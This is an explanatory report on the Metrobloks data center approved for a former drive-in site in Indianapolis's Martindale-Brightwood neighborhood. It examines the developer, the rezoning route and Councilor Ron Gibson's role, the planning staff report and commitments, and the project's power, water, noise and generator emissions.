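# The Metrobloks data center in Indianapolis and Ron Gibson's part in its approval

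## The project, the developer and the bodies that decided

Metrobloks, a data center developer based in Los Angeles, plans to build on nearly 14 acres in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood on the near northeast side of Indianapolis. In October 2025 it asked the city to rezone the land, which means changing the uses the law allows there. The appointed Metropolitan Development Commission approved the request six to two on April 1, 2026, and the elected City-County Council approved it on May 4. Ron Gibson, the Democratic councilor whose district includes the site, spoke in favor of the project at the April hearing. He is not a member of the commission, so the common claim that he voted for the data center in early April is wrong.

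Mirror Indy (2026), a nonprofit local newsroom, calls the data center a $500 million project, while Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026) reports that Metrobloks plans to spend $250 million to develop the campus. The lower figure may leave out the equipment inside the buildings, but that is a guess. In early December 2026, the company's request for tax breaks was still unresolved, as was a lawsuit in which residents and the Hoosier Environmental Council ask a court to declare the rezoning invalid.

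### The developer

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process digital information for users elsewhere. The growth of artificial intelligence has driven much of the recent demand for them, according to *Martindale-Brightwood residents take data center fight to court, citing environmental racism* (2026) by WFYI, a public broadcaster in Indianapolis. The largest, called hyperscale data centers, typically serve one giant cloud or AI company. Metrobloks instead markets "multi-tenant" buildings, where several firms rent space, power and cooling from the developer. It wants these buildings inside cities because being closer to users reduces latency, the delay in each exchange of data.

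Ernest Popescu, the chief executive, founded the company in May 2024. According to *Ernest Popescu*, a friendly profile in Technology Magazine, he had earlier run the team that bought and developed data centers in the Americas for Amazon's cloud business. In three years, that team took on more than 10,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, meaning the electrical power that data centers can draw at once. Popescu then managed data center development at Facebook, now Meta, and moved to Iron Mountain, where he assembled a pipeline of another 2,000 MW. His experience is with the industry's biggest buyers, and he argues for Metrobloks on the grounds that developers chasing those buyers have neglected everyone else. The customers he describes apologize for needing "only" 1 MW or half of one.

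Metrobloks announced a modest first investment round of $5.2 million in June 2024 (Oladimeji, 2024, *Metrobloks raises $5.2 million in funding round*). Current Equity Partners led the round and Serena Capital joined it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center startup Metrobloks raises $5.2 million funding*. PJ Fielding, Current Equity's managing partner, has since sat on the Metrobloks board and led the company's fundraising for land.

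That round comes to about one percent of the $500 million reported for Indianapolis, so most of the money has to come from others. Popescu has been open about this. ION Analytics' *Metrobloks eyes range of datacentre JVs and acquisitions* describes a plan to grow through joint ventures and acquisitions as well as new construction. In Missouri, Metrobloks has already partnered with the real estate firm Lincoln Property Company. In Metrobloks' *Launching in Kansas City Metro* (2026), a Lincoln executive says Metrobloks is good at delivering "development-ready" sites and Lincoln at executing complex projects. If Indianapolis follows that pattern, another firm may help build and run the data center for which Metrobloks won the rezoning, and anyone relying on Metrobloks' promises to the neighborhood would want to know whether that firm is also bound by them.

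Metrobloks had probably not finished a data center anywhere when it came to Indianapolis. Indy Liberation Center (2025), an activist group opposed to the project, wrote in October 2025 that the company had built none. The group contrasted this with a report by the television station WRTV on a September meeting, which paraphrased Popescu as telling residents that Metrobloks had centers in six metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Kansas City. The group's claim deserves some caution because it opposes the project, but the company's own announcements are consistent with it. Metrobloks (2025) announced in March 2025 that it had bought about four acres in Miami and intended to develop a 15.2 MW building there. In April 2026, almost seven months after the meeting, it described its 30 acres in Liberty, near Kansas City, as "newly acquired" and the campus there as planned.

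Popescu may have been counting sites under contract. Technology Magazine (2025) reported in April that Metrobloks had exclusive control of four sites and had completed its first land purchase. None of these accounts describes a Metrobloks data center in operation. Without one, the residents can't check the company's assurances about noise, water or power against a running building.

WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood data center advances despite months of resident pushback* (2026) reports that Metrobloks presented itself at hearings and public meetings as a small business that develops small data centers in cities. Alejandro Maldonado, a co-founder, wrote in an email quoted in WFYI's *Metrobloks files re-zoning proposal with Indianapolis for Martindale Brightwood data center* that "Metrobloks does not develop hyperscale data centers." The Indianapolis project is small in land area. The campus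 that Sabey Data Centers plans in Decatur Township, on the southwest side of the county, covers 130 acres, more than nine times as much, and the commission approved it two weeks earlier.

Maldonado's sentence no longer describes the company well. On April 13, 2026, twelve days after the commission's vote, Metrobloks announced that the Liberty campus would "support hyperscale, AI and enterprise data center workloads", starting at 150 MW. The Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Metrobloks announces plans for $1.4 billion data center in Liberty* describes three buildings with 568,800 square feet of floor space. Half a year before it filed in Indianapolis, the company had also said that its small Miami building was meant partly for hyperscale customers. "Not hyperscale" is best read as referring to the size of the Indianapolis buildings, not to who will rent them, since a very large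 technology company can also lease space in a small data center.

Metrobloks has not publicly named a tenant for Indianapolis. It has said the center would support low-latency computing for AI, gaming, internet-connected devices and other data-heavy services (Rauworth, 2025, *Martindale Brightwood residents urged to attend meeting on new data center proposal*). Popescu has sold investors from the start on "AI at the Edge", meaning AI that runs close to the people and devices using it instead of on a distant campus. That suggests inference, the work of running a finished model to answer requests, more than training the largest models. But tenants in a multi-tenant building decide what their machines do, so nobody can say how much of the work in Martindale-Brightwood would be AI until some of them sign.

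### The site

The site is at 2505 North Sherman Drive, near 25th Street. (Some reports have Sherman Avenue.) It was home to the Sherman Drive-In Theater, which closed in the 1980s, and accounts of its later use differ slightly. WFYI calls the land a vacant lot, and Rauworth (2026) writes in *Metrobloks data center moves forward in Martindale Brightwood after rezoning approval* that it has gone largely unused for decades. Maldonado told WFYI that the parcel had served as "a truck facility and railyard", without giving dates. The discrepancy is minor, but disuse is one of the main arguments for the project. Gibson welcomed the commission's vote as a step toward returning an "underutilized" site to productive use. If trucks used the land after the theater closed, it may well be underutilized, but it has not sat empty the whole time.

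Homes, a public library and one of the area's only grocery stores are near the site (Benson, 2026, *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers*). The company's drawings show two "data halls" along Sherman and the railroad tracks that follow Massachusetts Avenue. The parcel has an industrial edge and a residential one, so people on either side of the dispute can describe it accurately but incompletely.

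In 2024 Metrobloks said on its website that it was looking for 5 to 20 acres close to an electrical substation or a high-voltage line able to supply at least 20 MW. The 14-acre lot is within that range, although Indianapolis was not among the cities the company then listed as its focus.

Sherman Investments LLC appears to own the land. The residents' complaint names it as a defendant alongside Metrobloks and the commission, as would be expected if it is the owner, but WFYI's report on the suit does not state its role. Developers commonly seek a rezoning before they buy, so it would not be unusual for the applicant and the owner to be different companies.

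### The route of a rezoning

Indianapolis and the surrounding Marion County share one government, so their legislature is called the City-County Council. Its 25 elected members are the last to consider a rezoning.

The developer first files a petition with the Department of Metropolitan Development, as Metrobloks did on October 16, 2025. A petition can also include requests for variances, which let one project depart from a particular zoning rule. Metrobloks needed variances for the height of its buildings and their distance from the road, among other things. The department's planning staff study the case and write an advisory report, but they have no vote.

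The case then goes to a hearing examiner, an official who holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation. The examiner's authority comes from the Metropolitan Development Commission, whose *Resolution No. 2025-P-003* (2025) cites a state law allowing it to designate examiners to hold hearings or make decisions on its behalf. Remonstrators, Indiana's term for people or groups formally opposing a petition, can argue against it at the hearing and continue to the next stage if they lose. The examiner recommended the Metrobloks rezoning on February 12, 2026, and neighborhood organizer Cierra Johnson said the same day that the community would appeal.

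The mayor fills five of the Metropolitan Development Commission's nine seats and the council fills four, according to Documenters' *Marion County Metropolitan Development Commission*, a guide for people who take notes at public meetings. Focal News' *Martindale Brightwood Residents Face Unelected Board in Data Center Tax Fight* (2026), an unsigned local report, counted seven sitting members on December 3, four appointed by the mayor and three by the council. Besides rezonings, the commission handles some variances, city redevelopment contracts and certain tax breaks. It voted on the land in April and is also due to decide on the company's tax request.

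The mayor therefore picks a majority of the commission when all the seats are full. In February, residents asked Mayor Joe Hogsett to stop the project. His spokesperson replied that he would not get involved in rezoning cases and that earlier administrations had followed the same practice.

News reports correctly said on April 1 that the commission had approved the project, but the rezoning still needed the council's approval. This is usually close to a formality, because the council passes the commission's cases in batches. The exception is the call-down, a request that the council take one rezoning out of the batch, hold a public hearing and vote on it separately. The full council can then overrule the commission. Councilor Michael-Paul Hart used the procedure in 2025 against a much larger data center that Google proposed in Franklin Township, and Google withdrew the proposal that September.

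It is unclear which councilors may call a case down. WFYI wrote that "councilors" could do it, which suggests any of the 25. LegiScan's *Indiana 2014 SB0174 Amended* (2014), a summary of a state senate bill, describes a narrower rule, under which the member whose district contains the land may ask the council's president to have the proposal considered. A bill summary from 2014 is weak evidence for the rule in force in 2026, and it does not establish that other councilors have no route of their own, but it fits the usual understanding of the call-down as the district councilor's tool. Gibson, the councilor for Martindale-Brightwood, announced after the April vote that he did not intend to call the case down. He therefore influenced the rezoning partly by declining to act, which a list of the commission's votes would not show.

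### Dates

- September 23, 2025: Metrobloks meets residents at Frederick Douglass Park, the first community meeting by Indy Liberation Center's account.
- October 16, 2025: Metrobloks files its rezoning petition.
- February 2, 2026: Residents question the company and its lawyers at another public meeting.
- February 12, 2026: The hearing examiner recommends the rezoning.
- April 1, 2026: The commission approves it, 6-2.
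- May 4, 2026: The council approves it.
- July 10, 2026: Indianapolis Business Journal reports that development staff recommend tax breaks.
- October 7, 2026: Indy Economic Development, Inc., the nonprofit that acts as the city's economic development organization, holds a community meeting on the tax package.
- December 16, 2026: The commission is due to take up the tax breaks, according to Focal News.

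## What the city's planning file shows

The Metrobloks petition has two case numbers, 2025-ZON-124 for the rezoning and 2025-VAR-012 for the variances. Kathleen Blackham, a senior planner, reviewed it. Planning staff recommended approval and gave their reasons in a report that the Department of Metropolitan Development (2026) prepared for the hearing examiner's session on February 12, 2026.

Staff reports like this one deal with land use, so planners look at what the zoning allows, what the city's long-range plan recommends for the area, how large the buildings are and how vehicles get in and out. The file is good evidence on those matters but weak on most others. The staff's analysis doesn't estimate how much electricity or water the data center would use, and it doesn't cover air quality, taxes or whether Metrobloks has ever run a data center. Staff considered a noise study that the company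 submitted, but otherwise did little environmental checking beyond noting that the land lies outside the floodway and the protected areas around drinking-water wells. Their recommendation shows that planners thought a data center suited this land, but it isn't evidence that anyone at the city had verified the company's engineering.

### The request

The 13.68 acres had I-2 zoning, the city's light industrial category. Metrobloks asked the city to rezone them to C-S, a flexible commercial category that allows a mix of uses on one site. The petitioner proposes those uses in a written statement, and Metrobloks listed a data center, offices (business, professional or government) and every use that I-2 already allows. The new zoning would therefore still permit a warehouse if the data center fell through.

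Staff do not explain why a data center could not go ahead under I-2. Another developer, ATC Watertown, had also asked for C-S zoning to put a data center on seven acres in Pike Township, but it withdrew its petition on the day the examiner heard the Metrobloks case, according to the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Hearing Results* (2026). Two petitions are limited evidence, but they suggest that developers were using C-S because the older categories did not clearly cover data centers.

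Despite this flexibility, every C-S project must be a "superior land development", conform to the county's comprehensive plan, be compatible with its neighbors and provide adequately for drainage, sanitation and public utilities. Staff quote these requirements in full but do not go through them one by one. Their analysis doesn't explain how they concluded that utilities would be adequate, even though the building's main input is electricity.

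The file also adds to the evidence on whether the land had sat empty. City planning staff recorded its current use as "truck and trailer parking", so they did not treat the site as vacant when they recommended approval.

### The buildings

The site plan, dated October 17, 2025, shows two buildings. The larger, at about 112,640 square feet, would run along the railroad and Massachusetts Avenue. The smaller, at about 55,500 square feet, would face North Sherman Drive. Both driveways would open onto Sherman, and the southern one would be the main entrance. A security fence would surround the site, and Metrobloks would plant and maintain a public pocket park between the fence and the street. WRTV reported that the application also shows a power substation, which staff leave out of their description of the plan.

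Staff label the plan "conceptual". Under the company's C-S statement, Metrobloks may build in phases and may later rearrange the site in ways that increase the number of buildings, subject to "Administrator Approval", which is a sign-off by the city's planning administrator, normally without a new public hearing. The two-building drawing is therefore a fair guide to what the company intended in late 2025, but not a firm limit on what it can build.

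The site plan also covers more land than the petition. It includes a parcel on the northern edge that Metrobloks left out of the rezoning, so that parcel stays zoned I-2.

### The three variances

C-S rules cap buildings at 38 feet, and Metrobloks asked for 70, which staff acknowledged was almost double. The city's parks department was concerned about the view from Brightwood Park, Pogues Run Art and Nature Park, and the park at Colorado and 29th Street, so it asked for earthen mounds and year-round screening. Staff added that columnar evergreens should stand along Sherman Drive. They supported the height only on the condition of "substantial visual buffering", to be detailed in a landscape plan before the city issues a permit. The evergreens would take many years to approach 70 feet, so at first they would hide only the lower part of the walls.

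The second variance concerns the front setback, the distance between a building and the street. The ordinance sets a maximum of 65 feet here, and Metrobloks asked to have no maximum. This is probably the least troubling of the requests for people living opposite, since it lets the company put the building farther away, though it doesn't require any particular distance. Staff observed that the setback would resemble that of the shopping center to the south and that the pocket park would act as a buffer.

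The third is about parking. The ordinance requires at least one space for every 1,500 square feet of floor area. The two buildings total 168,140 square feet, so they would need at least 112 spaces. Metrobloks asked to provide 60.

That calculation assumes that the two figures are total floor area, but the staff report does not specify whether they are floor area or footprint, the ground a building covers. A 70-foot building has room for more than one story. If the figures are footprints and each building has two full floors, the total floor area would be 336,280 square feet and the requirement would be 224 spaces. The lot is large enough for either reading, since buildings with a combined footprint of 168,140 square feet would cover only about 28 percent of it. So 112 spaces is best treated as the lowest plausible requirement, and the reduction Metrobloks obtained was about half, or possibly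 considerably more.

Staff also give two other parking numbers without reconciling them. The company promises about 70 spaces in its C-S statement, and the site plan shows about 80. Most likely, 60 is the minimum Metrobloks wanted the city to accept, and the others are estimates of what it would build. Some of the 80 could also be on the northern parcel outside the rezoning. All three numbers are below 112, so the company needed the variance whichever is right.

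Staff supported the reduction in parking because a data center, once running, needs fewer workers than an ordinary factory or office. That reasoning is sensible, but it also shows that staff expected the site to employ few people for its size, which is relevant to any promises of jobs.

The hearing examiner granted all three variances on February 12, and opponents have since attacked them in court.

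### Why staff recommended approval

The comprehensive plan recommends light industry for this land and places it in an Industrial Reserve, a designation meant to keep large, well-connected tracts available for industrial employers. Staff supported the rezoning because they concluded that the proposed uses "would align" with both the recommendation and the designation.

Several facts support this. The land was already zoned industrial, a railroad runs along one side, and there is more industry to the east. If Metrobloks had been turned down, the owner could still have brought in any light industrial use that I-2 permits, possibly one with more truck traffic than a data center, and the site would not have become housing or a park. Under the plan, industrial sites should also feed onto a major road instead of residential streets, and Sherman Drive is a primary arterial.

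The problem is a third condition, which staff quote in their report. The plan withdraws its recommendation of light industry where it would be "adjacent to a living or mixed-use typology". "Typology" is the plan's term for a type of neighborhood, and "living" typologies are mainly residential. Single-family houses stand directly across Sherman Drive from the site, on land zoned residential. Staff mention the houses but don't discuss whether the condition applies to them.

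Whether the condition applies depends on whether land across a street counts as adjacent and how the land-use map classifies the far side of Sherman. The road's right-of-way is currently 58 feet wide, a small gap between a house and a 70-foot building, but a planner could reasonably treat an arterial road as a boundary between two areas. The condition refers to the map's categories, not to existing buildings, and staff give only the zoning. A residential classification seems likely for a block of houses, but the report doesn't confirm it.

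The map marks this site for light industry, but that label alone doesn't settle whether industry is acceptable near these houses. If the label settled every case, the condition about neighboring land would never have any effect. That condition presumably exists for sites like this one, on the edge between industry and housing.

Staff also assumed that a data center is light industry. The guidance they applied, the Metropolitan Development Commission's *Marion County Land Use Plan Pattern Book* (2019), defines light industrial uses as those that create minimal light, odor, noise or vibration and involve no hazardous materials, and gives warehousing and logistics as examples. It treats any use that needs an air or wastewater permit from the state's environmental agency as heavy industrial. The Metrobloks proposal includes 36 electrical generators, and staff do not discuss whether they would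 need such a permit or what fuel the company would store for them. If the generators do need a permit, the guidance, read literally, makes the project heavy industry, which the city's plan does not recommend for this site. Staff could reasonably have argued that backup equipment shouldn't decide how the city classifies a whole building, since a large warehouse with generators would then be heavy industry too, but they did not.

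A smaller problem is that Metrobloks asked for offices. The Industrial Reserve removes small-scale offices from the recommended uses for light industrial land, and larger offices were never among them. Staff found that the proposed uses aligned with the plan and did not exclude the offices from that finding.

None of this makes the rezoning unlawful. The commission adopted the Pattern Book as "a policy document, not law", and officials may depart from it. But departing from the plan is harder to justify in a C-S rezoning, because the zoning ordinance requires C-S projects to conform to it. The recommendation was defensible, but a paragraph on the houses would have made it considerably stronger.

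### The six commitments

Staff recommended approval on the condition that Metrobloks put six commitments in writing before the commission's hearing. A zoning commitment is a promise about how an owner will develop or use land. In Indiana, recorded commitments generally bind later owners as well, which matters for a developer that may bring in a partner or sell. In summary, the six are:

1. Enclose the mechanical, electrical, transformer and generator areas with sound-absorbing barriers no more than five feet from the equipment and rising at least eight feet above the rooftop units.
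2. Screen all mechanical equipment from the street and from adjoining properties.
3. Test equipment only between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m.
4. Follow a project document called "Information for the Martindale-Brightwood Community", which has a file date of October 1, 2025.
5. Before receiving a building permit, submit a report on how the owner or operator will measure and monitor noise at the property line.
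6. Before receiving that permit, submit final site, landscaping, lighting and building plans for the planning administrator's approval.

The first three are concrete enough for an inspector to check. The third covers only testing, so the generators could still run at night during a power failure. It has no exception for weekends.

The fourth turns what appears to be the company's own information document for residents into a standard for the development. It could bind Metrobloks to much more than the other five do. But it could also matter the least, because such documents are meant to inform and persuade, and hopeful statements in them are hard to enforce. The city and the owner could easily disagree later about which statements were promises.

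The fifth is weaker than it looks because its stated purpose is compliance with the rules on permitted noise, and staff note elsewhere in the same report that the Indianapolis ordinance specifies no noise limits. It also calls for a description of a monitoring method but doesn't set a decibel figure or a penalty.

The list of commitments omits the earthen mounds, evergreens and pocket park, all of which staff used to justify the height or the setback. It also omits the painted pedestrian crossings that staff wanted at the two driveways. These could still become binding through the October document or the final landscaping plan. If they are left to the landscaping plan, an administrator would decide how well the trees must hide a 70-foot building after the public hearings are over.

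### Earlier petitions for the site

Staff list three earlier attempts to change the uses allowed on this land, none of which succeeded. In 1995 the city denied a request to run a recycling facility and a transfer station for municipal garbage in two existing buildings at 2501 North Sherman Drive. In 2021 an applicant sought to rezone almost exactly the land in the Metrobloks case, moving 13.15 acres up to I-3, the medium industrial category, and another half acre to C-S for truck repair. The applicant withdrew that request, and a 2022 request for a truck terminal with heavy repair was also withdrawn.

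Owners and developers have tried for three decades to find a more intensive use for this site, and Metrobloks got further than the others. The staff report gives no reasons for the 1995 denial of a garbage transfer station, so it doesn't show whether the city was protecting the neighborhood. The denial is also a weak precedent for the Metrobloks case because a transfer station and a data center have different effects.

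The file lists 19 petitions in the vicinity going back to 1957. The city approved 18 and the applicant withdrew the other. None of them moved land toward housing. Five of the approvals since 1996 rezoned land from D-5, a residential category, to commercial or industrial categories. The largest, in 2002, rezoned 8.4 acres on Massachusetts Avenue for heavy industry and closed parts of four streets. At 4022 East 26th Street, the city granted variances for a warehouse or light industry in 1957, 1958, 1974 and 1986, then rezoned the lot from residential to commercial in 2020.

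Staff may not have listed every case, and many of these lots were small. Still, the pattern gives some documentary support to residents who describe industry moving closer to them one decision at a time. Planners judged the Metrobloks petition on its own, as they usually do, and did not comment on the cumulative change.

### From February to April

Neighborhood organizations had already obtained two postponements when the remonstrators appealed the examiner's recommendation. The commission postponed its own hearing from March 4 to April 1 at the request of Gibson, the district's councilor.

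The Department of Metropolitan Development had proposed the same six commitments in its report for January 15. They reappear word for word in the February report, the department's March version and the packet for the April 1 hearing of the Metropolitan Development Commission (2026). Months of objections had not led staff to ask the company for anything more. The packet predates the hearing, so Metrobloks may have made further promises there or in a separate agreement.

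Staff added one paragraph in April, about contamination. They had reviewed documents on possible pollution at the site and determined that these covered only 2507 North Sherman Drive, a property at the northwest corner that is not part of the rezoning. Opponents therefore cannot use the documents as direct proof that the 13.68 acres are contaminated, but staff cite no soil tests of that land, so the paragraph does not show that it is clean.

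The excluded property may also matter more than the paragraph implies, because it could well be the northern parcel that Metrobloks left out of the rezoning but included in its site plan. Staff identify one by its street address and the other by its parcel number, and do not say whether they are the same. If they are, the contamination documents concern land that the company intends to make part of its campus.

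## What the engineering figures show about power, water, noise and air

Almost every published figure on what the data center would use or emit comes from Metrobloks, directly or through trade listings that appear to repeat the company's specifications. Planning staff summarized the company's noise study without redoing it. Indy Economic Development (2026) told the commission in an April 1 letter that it had preliminarily evaluated utility and infrastructure impacts, but it gave no figures. The published figures are fairly consistent with one another, but some of the conclusions the company draws from them are weaker, especially on power.

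### Power

The Indiana Lawyer's *Martindale-Brightwood residents cite environmental concerns in suit against data center plan* puts the data center's capacity at 75 MW, while *$500m Data Center Approved For Construction Outside Indianapolis* (Young, 2026) reports 72 MW at full buildout. Data Center Map's *Metrobloks Indianapolis IND A1* listed a 75 MW target before the company had filed formal plans, so the higher figure is not a later increase.

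The gap is probably rounding. A vendor's listing titled *Metrobloks* lists the site's IT load, the power available to its computers, as 53 MW and its design power usage effectiveness (PUE) as 1.394. PUE is the electricity entering a data center divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so the extra 0.394 covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Multiplying 53 by 1.394 gives just under 74 MW, which is between the two reported totals. The 53 MW and 75 MW figures therefore most likely describe the same project measured at different points.

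A data center that drew 75 MW every hour of the year would use 657,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). The average American home uses 10 to 11 MWh a year, according to recent US Energy Information Administration figures, so this upper bound equals the annual use of roughly 60,000 to 65,000 homes. AES Indiana, the local electric utility, has more than 530,000 customers of all kinds, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *AES Indiana puts one solar-battery project online, gets OK for another*.

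Real consumption would be lower, because engineers size the supply for the worst hour of the year. Baxtel's *Metrobloks*, another trade listing, gives an annual average PUE of 1.2, which lowers the total to about 557,000 MWh a year with all 53 MW of computers at full capacity. Tenants also rarely use all the capacity they lease. If their machines averaged 80 percent, to take an illustrative figure, the site would use about 446,000 MWh a year, as much as 40,000 to 45,000 homes. In the vendor's listing, the first 7.2 MW arrives by March 2027 and the rest by late 2028. That schedule looks optimistic while the tax breaks and the lawsuit are unresolved.

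Gibson has defended the project as different from the larger data centers proposed elsewhere in the region. Sabey's project in Decatur Township would use 250 MW, more than three times as much as Metrobloks. But Metrobloks would use about 5.5 MW per acre on its much smaller site, compared with about 1.9 MW per acre on Sabey's 130 acres. Its total demand is also close to that of a three-building campus that the Atlanta developer DC BLOX proposed for a former Ford factory, which could use up to 78 MW (WFYI, 2026). Metrobloks' own planned building in Miami is 15.2 MW, about a fifth of the Indianapolis figure.

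Young's article gives the site 154,000 square feet of "whitespace", the floor that holds computers. That would be 92 percent of the 168,140 square feet on the site plan, an unusually high share for a building that also needs electrical rooms, corridors and offices. The site plan's figures are therefore probably footprints rather than total floor area, and the cut in required parking in the planning file was probably larger than half.

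### The "residential grid" and who pays

WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026) reports that a letter in the petition file claims the data center would draw electricity through contracts with AES Indiana and not from the residential grid. The claim is partly true. Power travels long distances on high-voltage lines, and substations reduce the voltage for the smaller lines that run along residential streets. A 75 MW customer is far too big for those smaller lines. According to WFYI, the Metrobloks proposal includes a high-voltage substation, so the data center would probably connect upstream of the wires and transformers that serve the houses on Sherman Drive and shouldn't strain them.

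Above that level, the same power plants and high-voltage lines supply homes, shops and data centers. A contract with the utility sets prices and terms but doesn't change where the electricity comes from. On a hot afternoon, when home air conditioners and the data center's chillers are both working hard, AES Indiana would have to supply up to 75 MW more. It has already looked for more supply. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AES Indiana seeks bids for new gas power units* describes a request for gas-fired capacity to serve "large-scale customers". Mirror Indy quoted a promise from Metrobloks to develop "without putting pressure on local water or power resources", which is too strong a claim about power.

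The same distinction affects who pays. The Indiana Lawyer reports that Metrobloks has committed to covering the full cost of AES Indiana's upgrades, and Indy Economic Development's letter lists a commitment to cover all related infrastructure costs. This substantially protects other customers from the cost of a substation and the lines that feed it. But a utility normally recovers the cost of a new power plant from its customers generally, through rates that state regulators approve. If a data center closes early or uses less power than the utility planned for, other customers can be left paying for capacity that nobody needs. Gibson went further than the reported commitment when he said that residents would bear no utility costs from the project.

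Utilities can write contracts that protect existing customers from stranded costs, the unpaid costs of equipment built for a customer who leaves. AES Indiana says its agreement with Google includes exit provisions meant to do this. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission issued its order on that agreement on October 7, 2026. Metrobloks' reported commitments include no comparable provisions, although its eventual contract might.

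### Cooling and water

Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water in cooling towers, which saves electricity but consumes water continuously. In closed-loop cooling, water carries the heat from the computers to chillers, large refrigeration units that can use fans to release it into the outside air. The chilled water then returns to the computers, so the loop, like a car's radiator, needs only occasional topping up.

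Saving water this way uses more electricity. *Building an Ethical Data Center*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, names this as the main drawback of closed-loop and air cooling. A presentation by the Alliance for Water Efficiency (2026) describes the same trade-off for equipment that cools a whole building, which scores higher on water efficiency and lower on energy efficiency. With 53 MW of computers, a PUE of 1.394 means everything else uses about 21 MW in the worst hour, and a PUE of 1.2 means it uses about 11 MW on average. Cooling would use most of that power, though an evaporative system would also need part of it.

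WFYI reports that filling the system would take about 19,000 gallons for the first building and about 47,500 for the second, or 66,500 in total. The Indiana Lawyer, citing city documents, gives about 60,000 gallons, plus 5,000 a year to replace evaporation. A difference of about 10 percent is unremarkable for a system at the concept stage. The annual top-up means that simpler descriptions of the system as taking water only once are not quite right, but the amount is tiny. A typical American household, at 300 gallons a day, uses 5,000 gallons in 17 days.

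The two fill volumes also suggest which building would be built first. The building planned for Sherman Drive is about half the size of the other and has fewer than half as many generators. If "first" means first to be built, the building with the 19,000-gallon fill is probably the one opposite the houses.

Metrobloks argues that its design uses far less water than the warehouses or light factories that the old zoning allowed. This is easy to believe for the cooling loop alone, which the company says would use 5,000 gallons a year. That is about 14 gallons a day, roughly what one or two employees use in toilets and sinks. But the figure leaves out the water the data center's own employees and landscaping would use. A quiet warehouse with a similar staff would use about as much water on site, so "far less" is fair mainly in comparison with busy warehouses and factories that use water in production.

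The comparison almost certainly reverses if it includes the water that power plants evaporate for cooling, because a warehouse uses a small fraction of the data center's electricity. If plants evaporate an average of 100 gallons per MWh, a modest assumption for a grid that relies on coal and gas, generating 557,000 MWh would take about 56 million gallons a year, some 11,000 times the loop's top-up. The true amount depends on which plants supply the power, and the water wouldn't come from the neighborhood's mains.

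Closed-loop cooling is still a reasonable choice for the site. American data centers evaporate roughly 95 gallons of water per MWh on average, and at that rate one of this size would take tens of millions of gallons a year from the local supply. Whether Metrobloks has to keep the design matters more to neighbors. The six commitments in the staff report don't mention closed-loop cooling. Unless another recorded commitment covers it, the obligation depends on the company's October 2025 information document, which the fourth commitment makes a standard for the development.

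### Noise

Metrobloks submitted an environmental noise study dated September 18, 2025, five days before its first community meeting. The Department of Metropolitan Development summarized the study without naming the firm that carried it out. The study consisted of a review of noise ordinances in the area and a preliminary acoustic model, which calculates how sound from the planned equipment would spread across nearby land. Department staff mention no measurements of existing noise, so the study as they describe it can't show how much louder Sherman Drive would become. That depends partly on how loud the road and the railroad already are.

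Indianapolis had no decibel limit to apply, so the study took its targets from other Indiana municipalities and US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidelines. It recommended no more than 55 dBA at the property line of single-family homes and 65 dBA at a commercial property line. dBA means decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of human hearing. An increase of 10 dBA is ten times the sound energy, and most people hear it as about twice as loud. A fact sheet from DC BLOX (2026) compares 65 decibels to normal conversation in a restaurant or open office.

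Fifty-five decibels is a respectable target for homes, and a later city proposal for data center zoning used the same number, according to Weekly View. But how strict that limit is depends on how the sound is measured. The EPA's best-known 55-decibel guideline is an average over a full day that adds 10 decibels to any sound at night. A chiller that runs day and night at a constant 55 dBA scores about 61 on that scale, and it would have to run at about 49 dBA to score 55. Staff do not specify which measure the study used.

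The model predicted that the chilled-water units and the generators would exceed the targets, so the study recommended sound barriers around both. Staff then made barriers the first of their six commitments. Reporting a problem with its client's equipment counts in the study's favor. The filing also had maps of the predicted sound, including one for the generators. But the staff's written analysis gives no predicted levels, with or without the barriers, so it doesn't explain why staff thought the barriers would be enough.

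Chillers and generators would bother neighbors in different ways. The chillers would run day and night and set the background sound. Their noise can meet the dBA target while people still notice a hum, because A-weighting, the adjustment behind dBA, discounts low frequencies. The generators would run rarely, and the rule limits their tests to between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. Hearing one generator tested during the day may be a poor guide to the noise of a power failure at night, however, because 36 identical machines at the same distance are about 16 decibels louder than one.

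DC BLOX offered firmer noise terms for its Indianapolis project. Its draft commitments from April 2026 would cap noise at the property line at 65 decibels during both normal and emergency operation (DC BLOX, 2026). The cap applies to the loudest moment, not an average. The company would test the sound at least once a year and send the results to the city's planning administrator and the district councilor. This limit is looser than the Metrobloks study's target for homes, but the six Metrobloks commitments include neither a noise limit nor yearly testing. The Indiana Lawyer reports that Metrobloks disclosed noise limits among its promises, but gives no figure.

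City of Linn Valley's *I asked a data-center engineer the hard questions* relays advice from an unnamed engineer who had seen newcomers to the industry sincerely believe they could control the sound and then fail. The engineer recommended an independent study that measures sound at the property line, including when the generators are running. Anonymous advice on a small city's website is weak evidence, but the warning about newcomers applies to Metrobloks, which has no data center known to be in operation.

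### Generators and air

The staff report does not give the generators' fuel, but WFYI describes dozens of diesel units, and Baxtel lists diesel standby generators of 2,750 kilowatts each. At that size, the site plan's 36 generators would have a combined capacity of 99 MW. Twenty-eight could carry 75 MW, leaving eight as spares. That margin is plausible for a business that sells uninterrupted service, which suggests that the listed size is about right. According to Purdue Polytechnic, the industry relies on diesel because it needs to keep operating when the grid fails.

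Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, both of which harm the lungs. The neighborhood's exposure would depend heavily on how long the engines run. According to city documents cited by the Indiana Lawyer, they would run 20 to 30 hours a year for testing and otherwise only in emergencies. DC BLOX's *Air Quality* (2026) gives about half an hour of testing a month plus four hours once a year, or 10 hours a year, so Metrobloks expects to test two to three times as long. If the 20 to 30 hours apply to each generator, which seems likely, testing alone would produce 720 to 1,080 engine-hours of exhaust a year.

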